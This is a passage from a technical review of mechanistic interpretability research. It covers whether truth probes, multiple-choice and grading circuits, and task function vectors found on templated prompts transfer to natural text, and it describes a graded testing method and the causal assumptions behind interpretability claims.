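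Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed how statements look while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered clauses to match Yoda's speech, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match. They trained new probes for each altered set, so their experiment tests whether a probe can still separate true from false, but not whether a direction found on the original statements still works.

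The study used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, to estimate how far each set was from the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes, small neural networks, and a method that asks the model directly all scored at least 0.96 on simple original statements, and their scores fell as perplexity rose. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form.

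The pattern held across four model families, but its strength varied greatly. With a neural-network probe, the fitted slope was −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and −0.07 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma. The slopes are hard to compare precisely because the paper gives −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another for the same Llama model and type of probe on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

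Two of the alterations don't fit the general pattern. Negation barely affected the retrained neural-network probes, so Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the trained probes rather than to the model's representations. Translation lowered the scores considerably without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation.

The results are weaker evidence about natural text than they may seem. Typos and Yoda's word order make a statement less like ordinary writing, while a sentence from an encyclopedia might be closer to a model's training data than "The city of Paris is in France". Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unnatural, and say that rewording statements into less common forms would be better but is hard to automate. They also found that topics with longer sentences were sometimes less robust, which is a more direct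 reason to expect problems with natural text.

### Longer conversations, personas and harder statements

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into conversations and tested probes on two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the statement, but very badly when small talk followed it.

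The researchers read only the last token of each conversation, so they could have missed information about the lie that the model stored at the full stop after it. Adding a closing request to consider whether the conversation contained lies greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations. A request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending. The researchers also subtracted each format's average activation, which can't be computed from a single new document.

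von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. People reviewed the 8,916 responses. Of eight probes from earlier work, many failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same persona prompt. Bürger was also on this team, whose conclusion is much less hopeful than that of *Truth is Universal*.

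A statement can also be harder to check but just as clear. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which the model can compare without counting, had an AUROC of 0.57 on the lists of five. Some information about truth was therefore present, but along a different direction. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the drop.

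Adding even a short instruction, "Is the following correct?", before a simple factual statement produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the original one. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts without the instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

### Why sentiment seems to transfer better

Part of the contrast between the sentiment and truth results comes from how they were tested. The sentiment ablation applied a direction from a film template to film reviews, while truth probes were tested on new topics, negation, counting and role-play. The patching results for sentiment also fell sharply on real phrases. Nobody knows whether removing a truth direction would affect a model's judgments of statements in news reports more or less than removing the sentiment direction affected its results on film reviews.

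Labeling is a bigger problem for truth than for sentiment. People can label the sentiment of almost any review by reading it. To label a statement as true, researchers must be sure that it is true and confident that the model knows it, so they choose facts that are also widely believed and often printed. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe might learn to detect whether a statement is commonly believed or found in textbooks, and still classify every training example correctly. Marks and Tegmark accept that they cannot rule this out with their simple statements.

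Sentiment also correlates with other features, and these correlations usually hold in natural text. A favourable review mostly contains favourable words, so a direction that partly tracks the words will still help on reviews. In "Paris is in France", truth coincides with a close association between the two places, but adding "not" makes the statement false while the association remains. Successful transfer to natural text can therefore mean either that a direction tracks the intended property or that it tracks a correlated feature that is just as common there.

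More varied training statements should help to remove such accompanying features, and Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. Defenders of truth directions can also give a reason why ordinary text would produce them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a direction, which helped it predict what came next. The paper reports a similar pattern in pretrained models.

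If representing truth helps a model predict what kind of statement will follow, representing what a particular writer is likely to claim should help too. These two properties differ when the writer is unreliable, but a probe trained on true and false sentences about cities cannot distinguish them.

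## Multiple-choice and rating prompts: mechanisms that depend on the answer format

In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, a short instruction changed the truth direction. The answer format a prompt asks for can matter as much, even when the question stays the same. A model asked for the colour of a banana may have to write "yellow", the letter of an option in a list, or "Yes" to a suggested colour. In each case it has to read what the prompt asks for, compute the answer and write it in the required form, and the format could affect any of these stages. If it affects only the writing, a mechanism found on multiple-choice questions might still explain how the model reaches the same answer in prose.

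### How Chinchilla picks a letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the writing stage in the language model Chinchilla. Chinchilla is now old, but it has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small, and few circuit studies have used a model that large. The prompts were MMLU exam questions on six topics that Chinchilla handled well. Each prompt listed four options labelled A to D and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be a letter.

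Producing the correct option's letter is a separate skill from identifying the correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, about the same as guessing, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four letters, and 32% when they compared the probabilities of the options' texts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% with letters and 65% with texts.

To find the circuit's last steps, the researchers calculated how much each head and MLP directly raised the right letter's logit relative to the average of the four. Just 45 parts (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers patched all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. The heads fell into four rough groups according to where they attend from the last token:

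- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right option and copy it to the output.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Single letter heads mostly attend to one label, whichever option is right.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information already there.

Correct letter heads depend on earlier parts of the circuit to identify the right option. Content gatherer heads, the most prominent of which is in layer 24, attend from the last token to the text of the right option. Their output changes the correct letter heads' queries to match the option's label. Lieberum and colleagues tested this part of the circuit less thoroughly.

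They then asked what the match between query and key represents. A query q and a key k can each be split into an average over many prompts and a deviation from it, so the attention score is

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · k̄ + δq · δk.

Only the last term contained much information about which label was correct. The researchers applied a singular value decomposition to the deviations and kept three dimensions, which captured 65% to 80% of the variance. Patching with only these three dimensions worked as well as patching with the full queries and keys. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for a question whose answer is C points towards the C corner.

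### Unfamiliar labels

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions represent "Nth item in a list", in which case the choice of labels should not matter. They tested this by changing the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence, or separating the options with full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks, made no significant difference. But with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but their deviations from the average were smaller. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

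The account therefore transferred across layouts but only partly across labels. The researchers wrote the heads' procedure as a short program with a variable for the item's number, but warned that calling it the item's number makes the heads sound more general than they are.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a different effect of unusual labels in smaller open models. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first, and switched to the prompt's letters only in late layers. Changing the subject of the questions had much less effect. In Olmo, layer 24 was decisive for the letter both when the model had to copy a colour from the prompt and when it had to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. But the decisive layers changed with the number of worked examples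 in the prompt.

### Choosing an option before naming it

The correct letter heads write out a choice that the model has already made. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for the point at which two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, make that choice. They trained probes to identify the right option in school science questions, then shuffled the labels while keeping the options in the same order. At the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify the right option's position but not its new label, while at the end of the prompt they could identify the label but not the position.

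This suggests that the model chooses an option first and finds its letter later. Patching only partly supports this. Replacing the information the probes used had a large effect at the final bracket but almost none at the line break after the last option, so the model may not use the choice in the form the probes read at that line break.

A simpler signal did have an effect earlier, at the line break after each option, where one direction separates right options from wrong ones. In prompts where two options had exchanged labels, the researchers moved the "right" value to the option that now had the original label. This restored 87% of the original label's logit in the Llama model and 45% in the Qwen model. The models therefore seem to score each option separately. Both stages are specific to multiple-choice prompts, though, and a model that answers without a list has no options to score this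 way.

### Why a grader's verdict depends on the scale

People often use language models to grade text, and the verdict can depend on whether they ask for a number or a label. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gemma-3-12B rates the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but earlier work found that ratings often disagree across scales.

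The paper proposes that one part of the model computes a judgment and other parts turn it into a number or a label. It covers five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and five tasks, including judging grammar, rating the similarity of two sentences and rating Yelp reviews. For each task, the researchers used the same texts to trace one circuit that produces a rating from 1 to 5 and another that produces a label such as "Yes" or "No". They call the overlap between the two circuits the latent evaluator and the rest of each circuit a task formatter. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit.

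The latent evaluator is shared between formats by definition, so the researchers needed other evidence that it does the judging. Ablating it destroyed the ratings in four of the models, and nearly always damaged factual knowledge less than ablating the same number of random parts. The damage could still be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, though random ablation lowered it further, to 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, the fifth model, accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random ablation, so in that model the evaluator is not specific to judging.

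The most direct test moved a judgment from the rating format to the label format. The researchers saved the evaluator's activations from a prompt that called for the top rating and inserted them into a label prompt that would normally lead to a negative answer. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the positive label at least 99% of the time on four tasks and 66% of the time on Yelp reviews. It never answered "5", so the later parts of the model had converted the inserted judgment into a label.

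Results in the other four models were much weaker. Of 19 combinations of model and task, only two had a success rate above 50%, and 11 were below 10%. The paper attributes this to the task formatters, which would place the inconsistency in the writing stage. It suggests that the formatter for one task fails because three labels compete there, but the transfer also worked only 5% of the time in Qwen2.5-14B on sentence similarity, which has two labels. The paper acknowledges that a failed transfer could instead mean that the evaluator's activations depend on the format, in which case the difference would lie in computing the answer. As evidence against this, it reports that changing the activations along a single direction still shifts the output on tasks where the full transfer mostly fails. The writing-stage explanation is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B but remains unsettled for the other four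 models.

The Yelp reviews matter most for transfer to natural text because customers wrote them for other readers, although the rating request is still a template. On these reviews, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the rating signal in three of the five models. Moving the judgment between formats worked for 31% of the reviews in Qwen2.5-14B, but for about 1% or less in the Llama and Gemma models.

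### Rewording the prompt and resampling the data

The paper also tested whether the rating circuits depend on the wording of the prompt. As a baseline, the researchers randomly split a task's examples in half, traced a circuit on each half, and computed the edge overlap (the Jaccard index) between the two circuits. They repeated this ten times and treated the average as a ceiling on the overlap to expect when the wording changes.

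They then reworded the instruction, changing "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." A second version also rephrased the question and renamed the field labels, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:". When Qwen2.5-7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, the reworded circuit had an edge overlap of 74.9% with the original, compared with a split-half ceiling of 65% to 70%. They conclude that rewording changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does.

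That figure is for the 200 highest-scoring edges. The paper's results for the top 100 edges are less uniform:

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Field labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence follows | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
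| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows | 65% | 54% | 43% |

On sentence similarity, rewording the prompts reduced circuit overlap to 16 to 18 points below the ceiling in both models. The ceiling is not strict, because in two rows the circuits overlapped more after rewording than the circuits from the two halves of the data did. Each half has less data and different sentences, while the reworded prompts presumably reuse the same sentences.

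Renaming the field labels caused a further drop of 11 to 28 points. Five of the six overlaps in the last column fall within the 24% to 49% range that the paper reports for circuits of different judging tasks. For Gemma on grammar, however, the 34% overlap is no lower than the overlap between two halves of the data. Parts generally overlapped more than edges, but for Gemma on grammar with the smallest circuits, the overlap between parts was only 38.5%, below the 45% minimum that the paper reports.

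The model still had to produce a rating from 1 to 5 after the labels changed, so the difference probably lies in how it processes the prompt. As with the template-dependent agreement circuits, testing whether the different edges have different functions would require running the original circuit on the new prompts.

### Instructions and worked examples

A prompt can specify a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or with worked examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo". Both kinds of prompt can have the same question and form of answer, so any difference in how the model processes them should begin in the reading stage.

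Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared instructions and examples using function vectors, which represent a task. For each method, they averaged each attention head's output over prompts that the model had answered correctly, then inserted this average into uninformative prompts, such as examples with shuffled answers. They then summed the average outputs of the 20 heads that most increased the right answer's probability to get the function vector. Instructions and examples shared seven of their 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B.

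Adding both vectors to a model usually improved accuracy more than adding either one alone, as expected if the vectors contain different information. But in some cases, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of prompt engage different, partly overlapping mechanisms, though they can't rule out a common representation that their method didn't detect.

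In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose output, converted into words, describes the task. When the task is to name a country's capital, one such head produces "cities". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared an average of 73% of these heads for a given task. Patching the heads' average outputs from either kind of prompt into a bare prompt such as "Japan:" had a similar effect, recovering between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. The heads were less active when the model answered wrongly, and increasing their activity corrected some of the errors.

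The 73% is consistent with the four shared heads out of 20 because the two teams selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues chose heads for their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose heads for the meaning of their output. In the second method, a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task in at least a tenth of the prompts. Yang and colleagues also expect the model to detect the task differently in the two kinds of prompt, and they regard the shared heads as only part of how it represents the task.

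Examples can also teach a model what format to answer in. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, computed function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites, from open-ended and multiple-choice examples. They used the same heads for both formats, but the two vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles. In one test, Llama-3.1-70B was given a mixture of opposites and French translations, then asked to complete "salty →". A vector for opposites from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector for opposites from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

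Opiełka and colleagues also found heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. Vectors built from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whether they came from English, French or multiple-choice examples. These vectors generally had less effect than function vectors when the format stayed the same, and almost none on prompts without examples. So the model represents the relation in a form that depends less on format, but the heads with the largest effect on its answers combine the relation with information about how to write the answer. A transfer test that varied only the wording and always asked for a single word would not have revealed the bracket.

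## How to test transfer in steps from template to natural text

In graded naturalism, the researcher tests a mechanism on a series of prompt sets that approach natural text one change at a time. A failure is then easier to explain than in a test that goes directly from a template to a novel, where many things change at once.

The five steps described here are an illustration. The procedure has no established name, and nobody seems to have published all of it as a method. Yao and colleagues came closest when they tested their agreement circuit on new sentence patterns, altered templates and openings from Wikipedia.

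### One fact in five settings

Suppose a researcher has found a circuit that tracks what is in a box. In every prompt there is a coin in a red box, and the model has to name what the red box contains. (The corpus passage here is invented and stands in for a real one.)

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Template | The coin is in the red box. The ring is in the blue box. The red box contains the |
| Reworded template | Someone left the coin in the red box, while the blue box holds the ring. Inside the red box is the |
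| Template with filler | The coin is in the red box. It had rained since breakfast. The ring is in the blue box. The road was quiet. The red box contains the |
| Story rewritten by a model | Nora dropped the coin into the red box, slid the ring off her finger and hid it in the blue one. The red box contains the |
| Passage from a corpus | He had kept the coin in the red box since the funeral, and when his sister lifted the lid she found the |

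On the template, swapping "coin" and "ring" gives a matching prompt whose correct answer is "ring", and the two prompts line up token by token. Rewording the sentences breaks the alignment across the set, because "coin" is the second word of one prompt and the fourth word of another. But the correct answer is still certain, and a program can still swap the nouns.

Filler changes the distance between the facts and the question, and the answer stays certain as long as the filler doesn't mention boxes or their contents. Rewording and filler each change one thing about the original template, so the researcher should also test them together before moving on to stories. Otherwise, a failure on the stories could come from combining the two.

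With a story, the answer is no longer certain, because the model that writes it may get a fact wrong or add that Nora later took the coin out again. A person therefore has to check it. The matching prompt is also harder to make, because swapping the nouns in the example would have Nora slide a coin off her finger. The last sentence of the prompt is still a template, which keeps the question the same but makes the prompt less natural.

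The corpus passage has no matching prompt unless the researcher writes one, and "coin" is only one reasonable continuation, since his sister might instead find the lining torn. Passages that do continue with the object are a selected sample, and they may have been in the model's training data. In Yao and colleagues' Wikipedia pairs, the log ratio between the right and wrong verb forms averaged 4.29 on what appear to be the original openings and 3.75 on what appear to be the hand-written counterparts. The model therefore seems to have favored the right form somewhat more strongly on text that may have been in its training data.

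Earlier studies have tried each step. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* traced circuits again on reworded prompts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between bindings, and Feng and colleagues had a model rewrite templated facts as stories and translate them into Spanish. The test of the agreement circuit on Wikipedia and the ablation of sentiment on film reviews used corpus text. None of these studies tested the same mechanism at all five steps.

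### What to measure at every step

If the model can't do the task on the new text, there is no working mechanism to compare. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should also do well on the matching prompts. They found that GPT-2 small scored 92% on indirect objects but 6% on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, so there would be little point in looking for its multiple-choice circuit. Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model gets both members right. Early in training, their models tended to choose singular verbs whatever the subject was, so they scored less than 2% on pairs, when they would have scored about half if each member were scored separately.

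Patching between steps tests whether the information has the same form in both kinds of text. Suppose the researcher writes a new template prompt, "The lamp is in the blue box. The spoon is in the red box", and ends it with a question about either box. The researcher then inserts the vector from its last token into the story about Nora, where the right answer is "coin". The two versions of the question together separate four possibilities:

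| What the inserted vector contains | Answer after a question about the red box | Answer after a question about the blue box |
|---|---|---|
| The box's place in the list | ring | coin |
| The box's colour | coin | ring |
| The answer itself | spoon | lamp |
| Nothing that the model uses in the story | coin | coin |

The researcher should also patch from one story into another. If this produces the predicted answer 80% of the time and patching from the template does so 60% of the time, the template's activations are three-quarters as effective as those from another story. If patching between stories also fails, the researcher has probably chosen the wrong layer or token, and the template's failure is only weak evidence against transfer.

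Patching a single direction is a stricter test than patching a head's whole output. Yao and colleagues found one direction in the output of head 13.7 that accounts for nearly all of the head's effect. On the template, replacing the activation along that direction had a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for replacing the whole output. Patching the same direction on the Wikipedia pairs would test whether the head represents grammatical number the same way there.

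Ablating a circuit should harm the behaviour under study more than others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists this property, specificity, alongside necessity and sufficiency, and suggests testing it with control behaviours. For the box circuit, a control could be another prediction in the same story, such as the word "finger" after "slid the ring off her". If ablation ruins that prediction too, it has probably damaged the model's general ability to read the story.

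Another comparison is to ablate random components of the same kind. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used synthetic sequences to identify four induction heads in OLMoE, an open language model, and then ablated them on OpenWebText at positions where copying gives the right token. The effect on the model's top prediction was 7.5 times that of ablating random heads in the same layers, and the effect on the right token's logit was 13.5 times as large. The paper concludes that the four heads are "the circuit doing induction on real text", but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that they matter for induction there, because other heads may also contribute.

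When the researcher runs a circuit on its own, the result depends on how many edges it includes. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Writing f(k) for the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the edges, they compute two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuit does the task well, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when the circuit behaves like the full model. Transfer tests need CMD because CPR is also higher when a circuit outperforms the model, as the indirect-object circuit did on the TripleIO prompts of Nainani and colleagues.

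### Reading the pattern of results

The case that the model uses the same mechanism on the template and the stories is strong if it answers well on the stories, inserting activations from the template has the predicted effect there, and ablating the template's circuit harms answers about boxes much more than other predictions. If ablation harms the answers but the inserted activations do nothing, the same components may carry the information in a different form. If the inserted activations work but ablation does little, the model may be using a backup route on the stories. If neither intervention has the expected effect and the model still answers correctly, it is probably using a different mechanism.

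The step at which transfer fails helps narrow down the cause. Suppose the box circuit works on reworded templates with filler but not on the stories. The researcher can add features of the stories to the template one at a time, such as a pronoun for the ring or a character who moves it.

A fall in task performance can look like a failure to transfer. Suppose that ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1 on the template and from 1.6 to 0.4 on the stories. The drop is smaller on the stories, 1.2 instead of 3, but in both cases the model loses 75% of its logit difference. The model favors the correct answer less strongly on the stories, but nothing suggests that it uses a different mechanism. This percentage stops being useful when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, so the researcher should set a minimum logit difference in advance.

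One could instead compare only the prompts that the model gets right, but those may be the stories most like the template. One could also make the template harder, such as by adding boxes, until the model does as badly on it as on the stories. This is also risky, because in the binding experiments a longer list of entities changed the mix of mechanisms.

Performance may also fall because the model has switched to a worse mechanism. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines circuit stability as a model's ability to apply a consistent reasoning process across inputs. In three case studies, stability or the lack of it predicted aspects of how well models generalise. If this applies to the box task, a circuit that varies from story to story could indicate that the model will fail on some stories.

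As with the agreement circuits, such variation means little without a baseline for how much circuits differ between samples of similar prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reruns a discovery algorithm on random subsamples of the data to obtain stability guarantees. Subsampling can reveal which parts of a circuit depend on a few examples, but it can't add sentence patterns that are missing from the original set.

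### Finding circuits when positions don't line up

Many automatic methods avoid the need for alignment by adding up an edge's scores over all token positions. But an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another then adds up to zero, so it looks unimportant. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this cancellation in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it changed 17% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, while drawing a different sample of prompts changed only about 4%.

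Their own method scores each edge separately at each position. To use it on prompts of different lengths, they introduce a dataset schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. In a prompt about how long a war lasted, "war" fills the subject span, and "Black Plague" fills the same span in another prompt. The score of an edge e between two spans is

score(e) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₑ′ gₓ(e′),

where N is the number of prompts and gₓ(e′) is the score of a single edge in prompt x. The inner sum covers every copy of that edge between tokens in the two spans. For the box task, "the red box" and "the old red box by the window" could fill the same span and count as one position.

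A language model can write the schema and apply it to the prompts. The schemas improved when Haklay and colleagues also told the language model which tokens most influenced the model under study. With this information, it separated the first two digits of a year from the last two, as people had done, instead of putting all four in one span. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas, and they needed far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. Of the three language models the researchers tried, all from 2024, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied the schemas reliably enough.

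The main limit is that every prompt must have the same spans in the same order. "The coin is in the red box" and "the red box holds the coin" order their spans differently, so one schema can't cover all the reworded box templates. A story that mentions the coin three times is even harder to fit. Scores are still summed within each span, so they could again cancel out in long spans. Haklay and colleagues tested the method only on templated tasks, one of which used 33 templates about people's professions.

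### Explaining one passage at a time

Information flow routes avoid the alignment problem by explaining each prediction separately. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) describes a method that works backwards from the predicted token, keeping the connections that contribute most to each vector. The method takes a single run of the model and needs no template or second prompt, so a researcher can apply it to any passage. Ferrando and Voita found that Llama 2 handles tokens of the same part of speech in similar ways, and that some of its components specialise in domains such as code or multilingual text.

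Patching from "coin" to "ring" isolates the parts of the model that respond to the object. Without a second prompt, a route for the prediction "coin" also includes whatever makes the model expect a noun after "the". Later parts of the model may also cancel a large contribution to a vector, leaving it with little effect on the answer, so the components on a route still need an ablation test.

Attribution graphs describe a single prompt in finer units. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, builds a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. The graph records how the active features affect one another and the output. The *circuit-tracer* library includes error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. With the library, users can also change a feature's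 value to check a graph against the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. The graphs describe a replacement model, which may reach the answer differently from the original model, and building them requires transcoders trained for the model being studied. The first version of the graphs also didn't explain why a head attends where it does. That is the central question in the story about Nora, where the model must attend to the coin and not the ring. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

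Each route or graph describes a single prediction, so one alone is not enough to test transfer. A researcher could trace 100 stories and look for parts that recur, but this would need the same baselines as any other comparison of circuits.

### Starting from stories

A researcher can also skip the template and look for components directly in natural text. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this for narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a story. They used 13,530 short texts from 18 genres and defined narrativity as the average of three ratings, each from 1 to 5, for the prominence of characters, the ordering of events and the vividness of the world.

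Researchers had a language model rate texts for narrativity and selected the components whose average activity correlated with it at 0.5 or higher. Then they ablated each selected set on 394 other texts, which people had rated, and checked whether prediction loss increased more on the more narrative ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the increase and narrativity was 0.84 for features from sparse autoencoders, 0.65 for neurons, 0.27 for attention heads and close to zero for random sets of the same size. Ablating the features also reduced performance on story completion and questions about stories more than random ablation did, without comparable harm to performance on science questions, although the effects differed between models and languages.

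These are causal results on non-templated text, but it is hard to say what the components do. Stories also tend to contain more past-tense verbs, personal names and pronouns than explanations do. A neuron that responds to "she" could therefore meet the threshold, and removing it would harm predictions most in stories. Some of the existing descriptions of the selected features concern grammar and syntax.

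Ablating random sets doesn't rule this out, because their members were not chosen for any connection to stories. Most sparse features are inactive on a given passage, so ablating a random set may remove very little. A stricter control would ablate components that track past tense or pronouns equally well but are less connected to narrativity. Liu and colleagues limit their causal claims to the sets as a whole.

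### The case for artificial prompts

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long debated the same problem. Some study the brain with single words or simple images, while others have people listen to stories or watch films. Critics object that the features of natural stimuli vary together. Common words in a story tend to be short, and a tense scene in a film may have louder music and more close-ups of faces. If a brain region responds to the scene, the experimenter can't easily tell which feature caused the response.

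Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a similar limit in language models for a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't recover either one separately, and more pairs of the same kind would not help. Separating them requires pairs in which the sentiment changes and the topic does not, which are easiest to get by writing them.

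One reply is that features also vary together in templates, often perfectly, as the subject and the second token do in the cabinet prompts. If two features of natural text are only partly correlated, a large enough corpus contains cases of one without the other.

Defenders of natural stimuli also argue that control is no use if the result applies only in the laboratory. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that, in quantitative research on cause and effect, an emphasis on internal validity (whether an experiment correctly identifies an effect in its own setting) has led researchers to neglect external validity and construct validity. Construct validity is whether the researcher has labelled the cause and the outcome correctly. On the box template, patching could establish that a head affects the answer, but the label "tracks what is in the box" would be wrong if the head only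 tracks which object came first.

In brain studies, a person can hear a story for the first time only once, but a researcher can run a language model on the same passage repeatedly, changing one word or one activation each time. These changes can add much of the control that natural text lacks. However, some passages don't allow a small edit, and those that do may be simpler than the rest.

The objection is therefore strongest when researchers search natural text for components that correlate with a property, as in the narrativity study. It is weaker when they intervene on natural text to test a precise hypothesis they already have from a template.

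### Which claims the evidence allows

Joshi and colleagues argue that whether an interpretability claim generalises depends on its causal assumptions, and that researchers should state these. They ask researchers to begin with the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For a patching experiment on the box circuit, it could be

effect(p) = average over prompts x from p of [output with the patch − output without it].

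Here effect(p) is the effect on prompts drawn from the distribution p. An experiment on templates estimates effect(template), while a claim about novels concerns effect(novels). To infer the second from the first, a researcher must assume that something stays the same when the text changes. Statisticians call the study of such assumptions transportability.

Joshi and colleagues also sort claims into three levels. A successful probe shows an association, which does not establish the effect of an intervention. An average effect over many prompts, in turn, does not establish what would have happened on a particular prompt. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Generalising from a single distribution of prompts was a common pattern. They say some of the claims that seem too strong may reflect loose wording, since verbs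 such as "encodes" can mean different things.

Some interpretability researchers prefer a more pragmatic standard and judge a method by whether it succeeds on well-chosen test tasks. By this standard, someone who wants to detect false statements in letters should test a probe on letters and needn't settle what it measures. This is reasonable as long as the letters stay much the same. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test is informative about other cases only if it rules out explanations that would fit the test results but fail elsewhere. A graded series of tests can rule out some of these explanations, because each step changes something they might depend on.

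Published papers seldom state such assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Two people checked 30 papers and reached the same conclusion, although the exact counts for some other criteria depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu propose that papers state whether a claim is causal, how the evidence supports it and which assumptions it needs, then test at least one assumption and explain what would follow if it failed.

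For the box circuit, a researcher might assume that the model records an object's box in the same form in stories as on the template. Patching from the template into the stories would test this. The researcher could say in advance that if this patch fails but story-to-story patching works, the claim will cover only prompts that state each fact in its own sentence.
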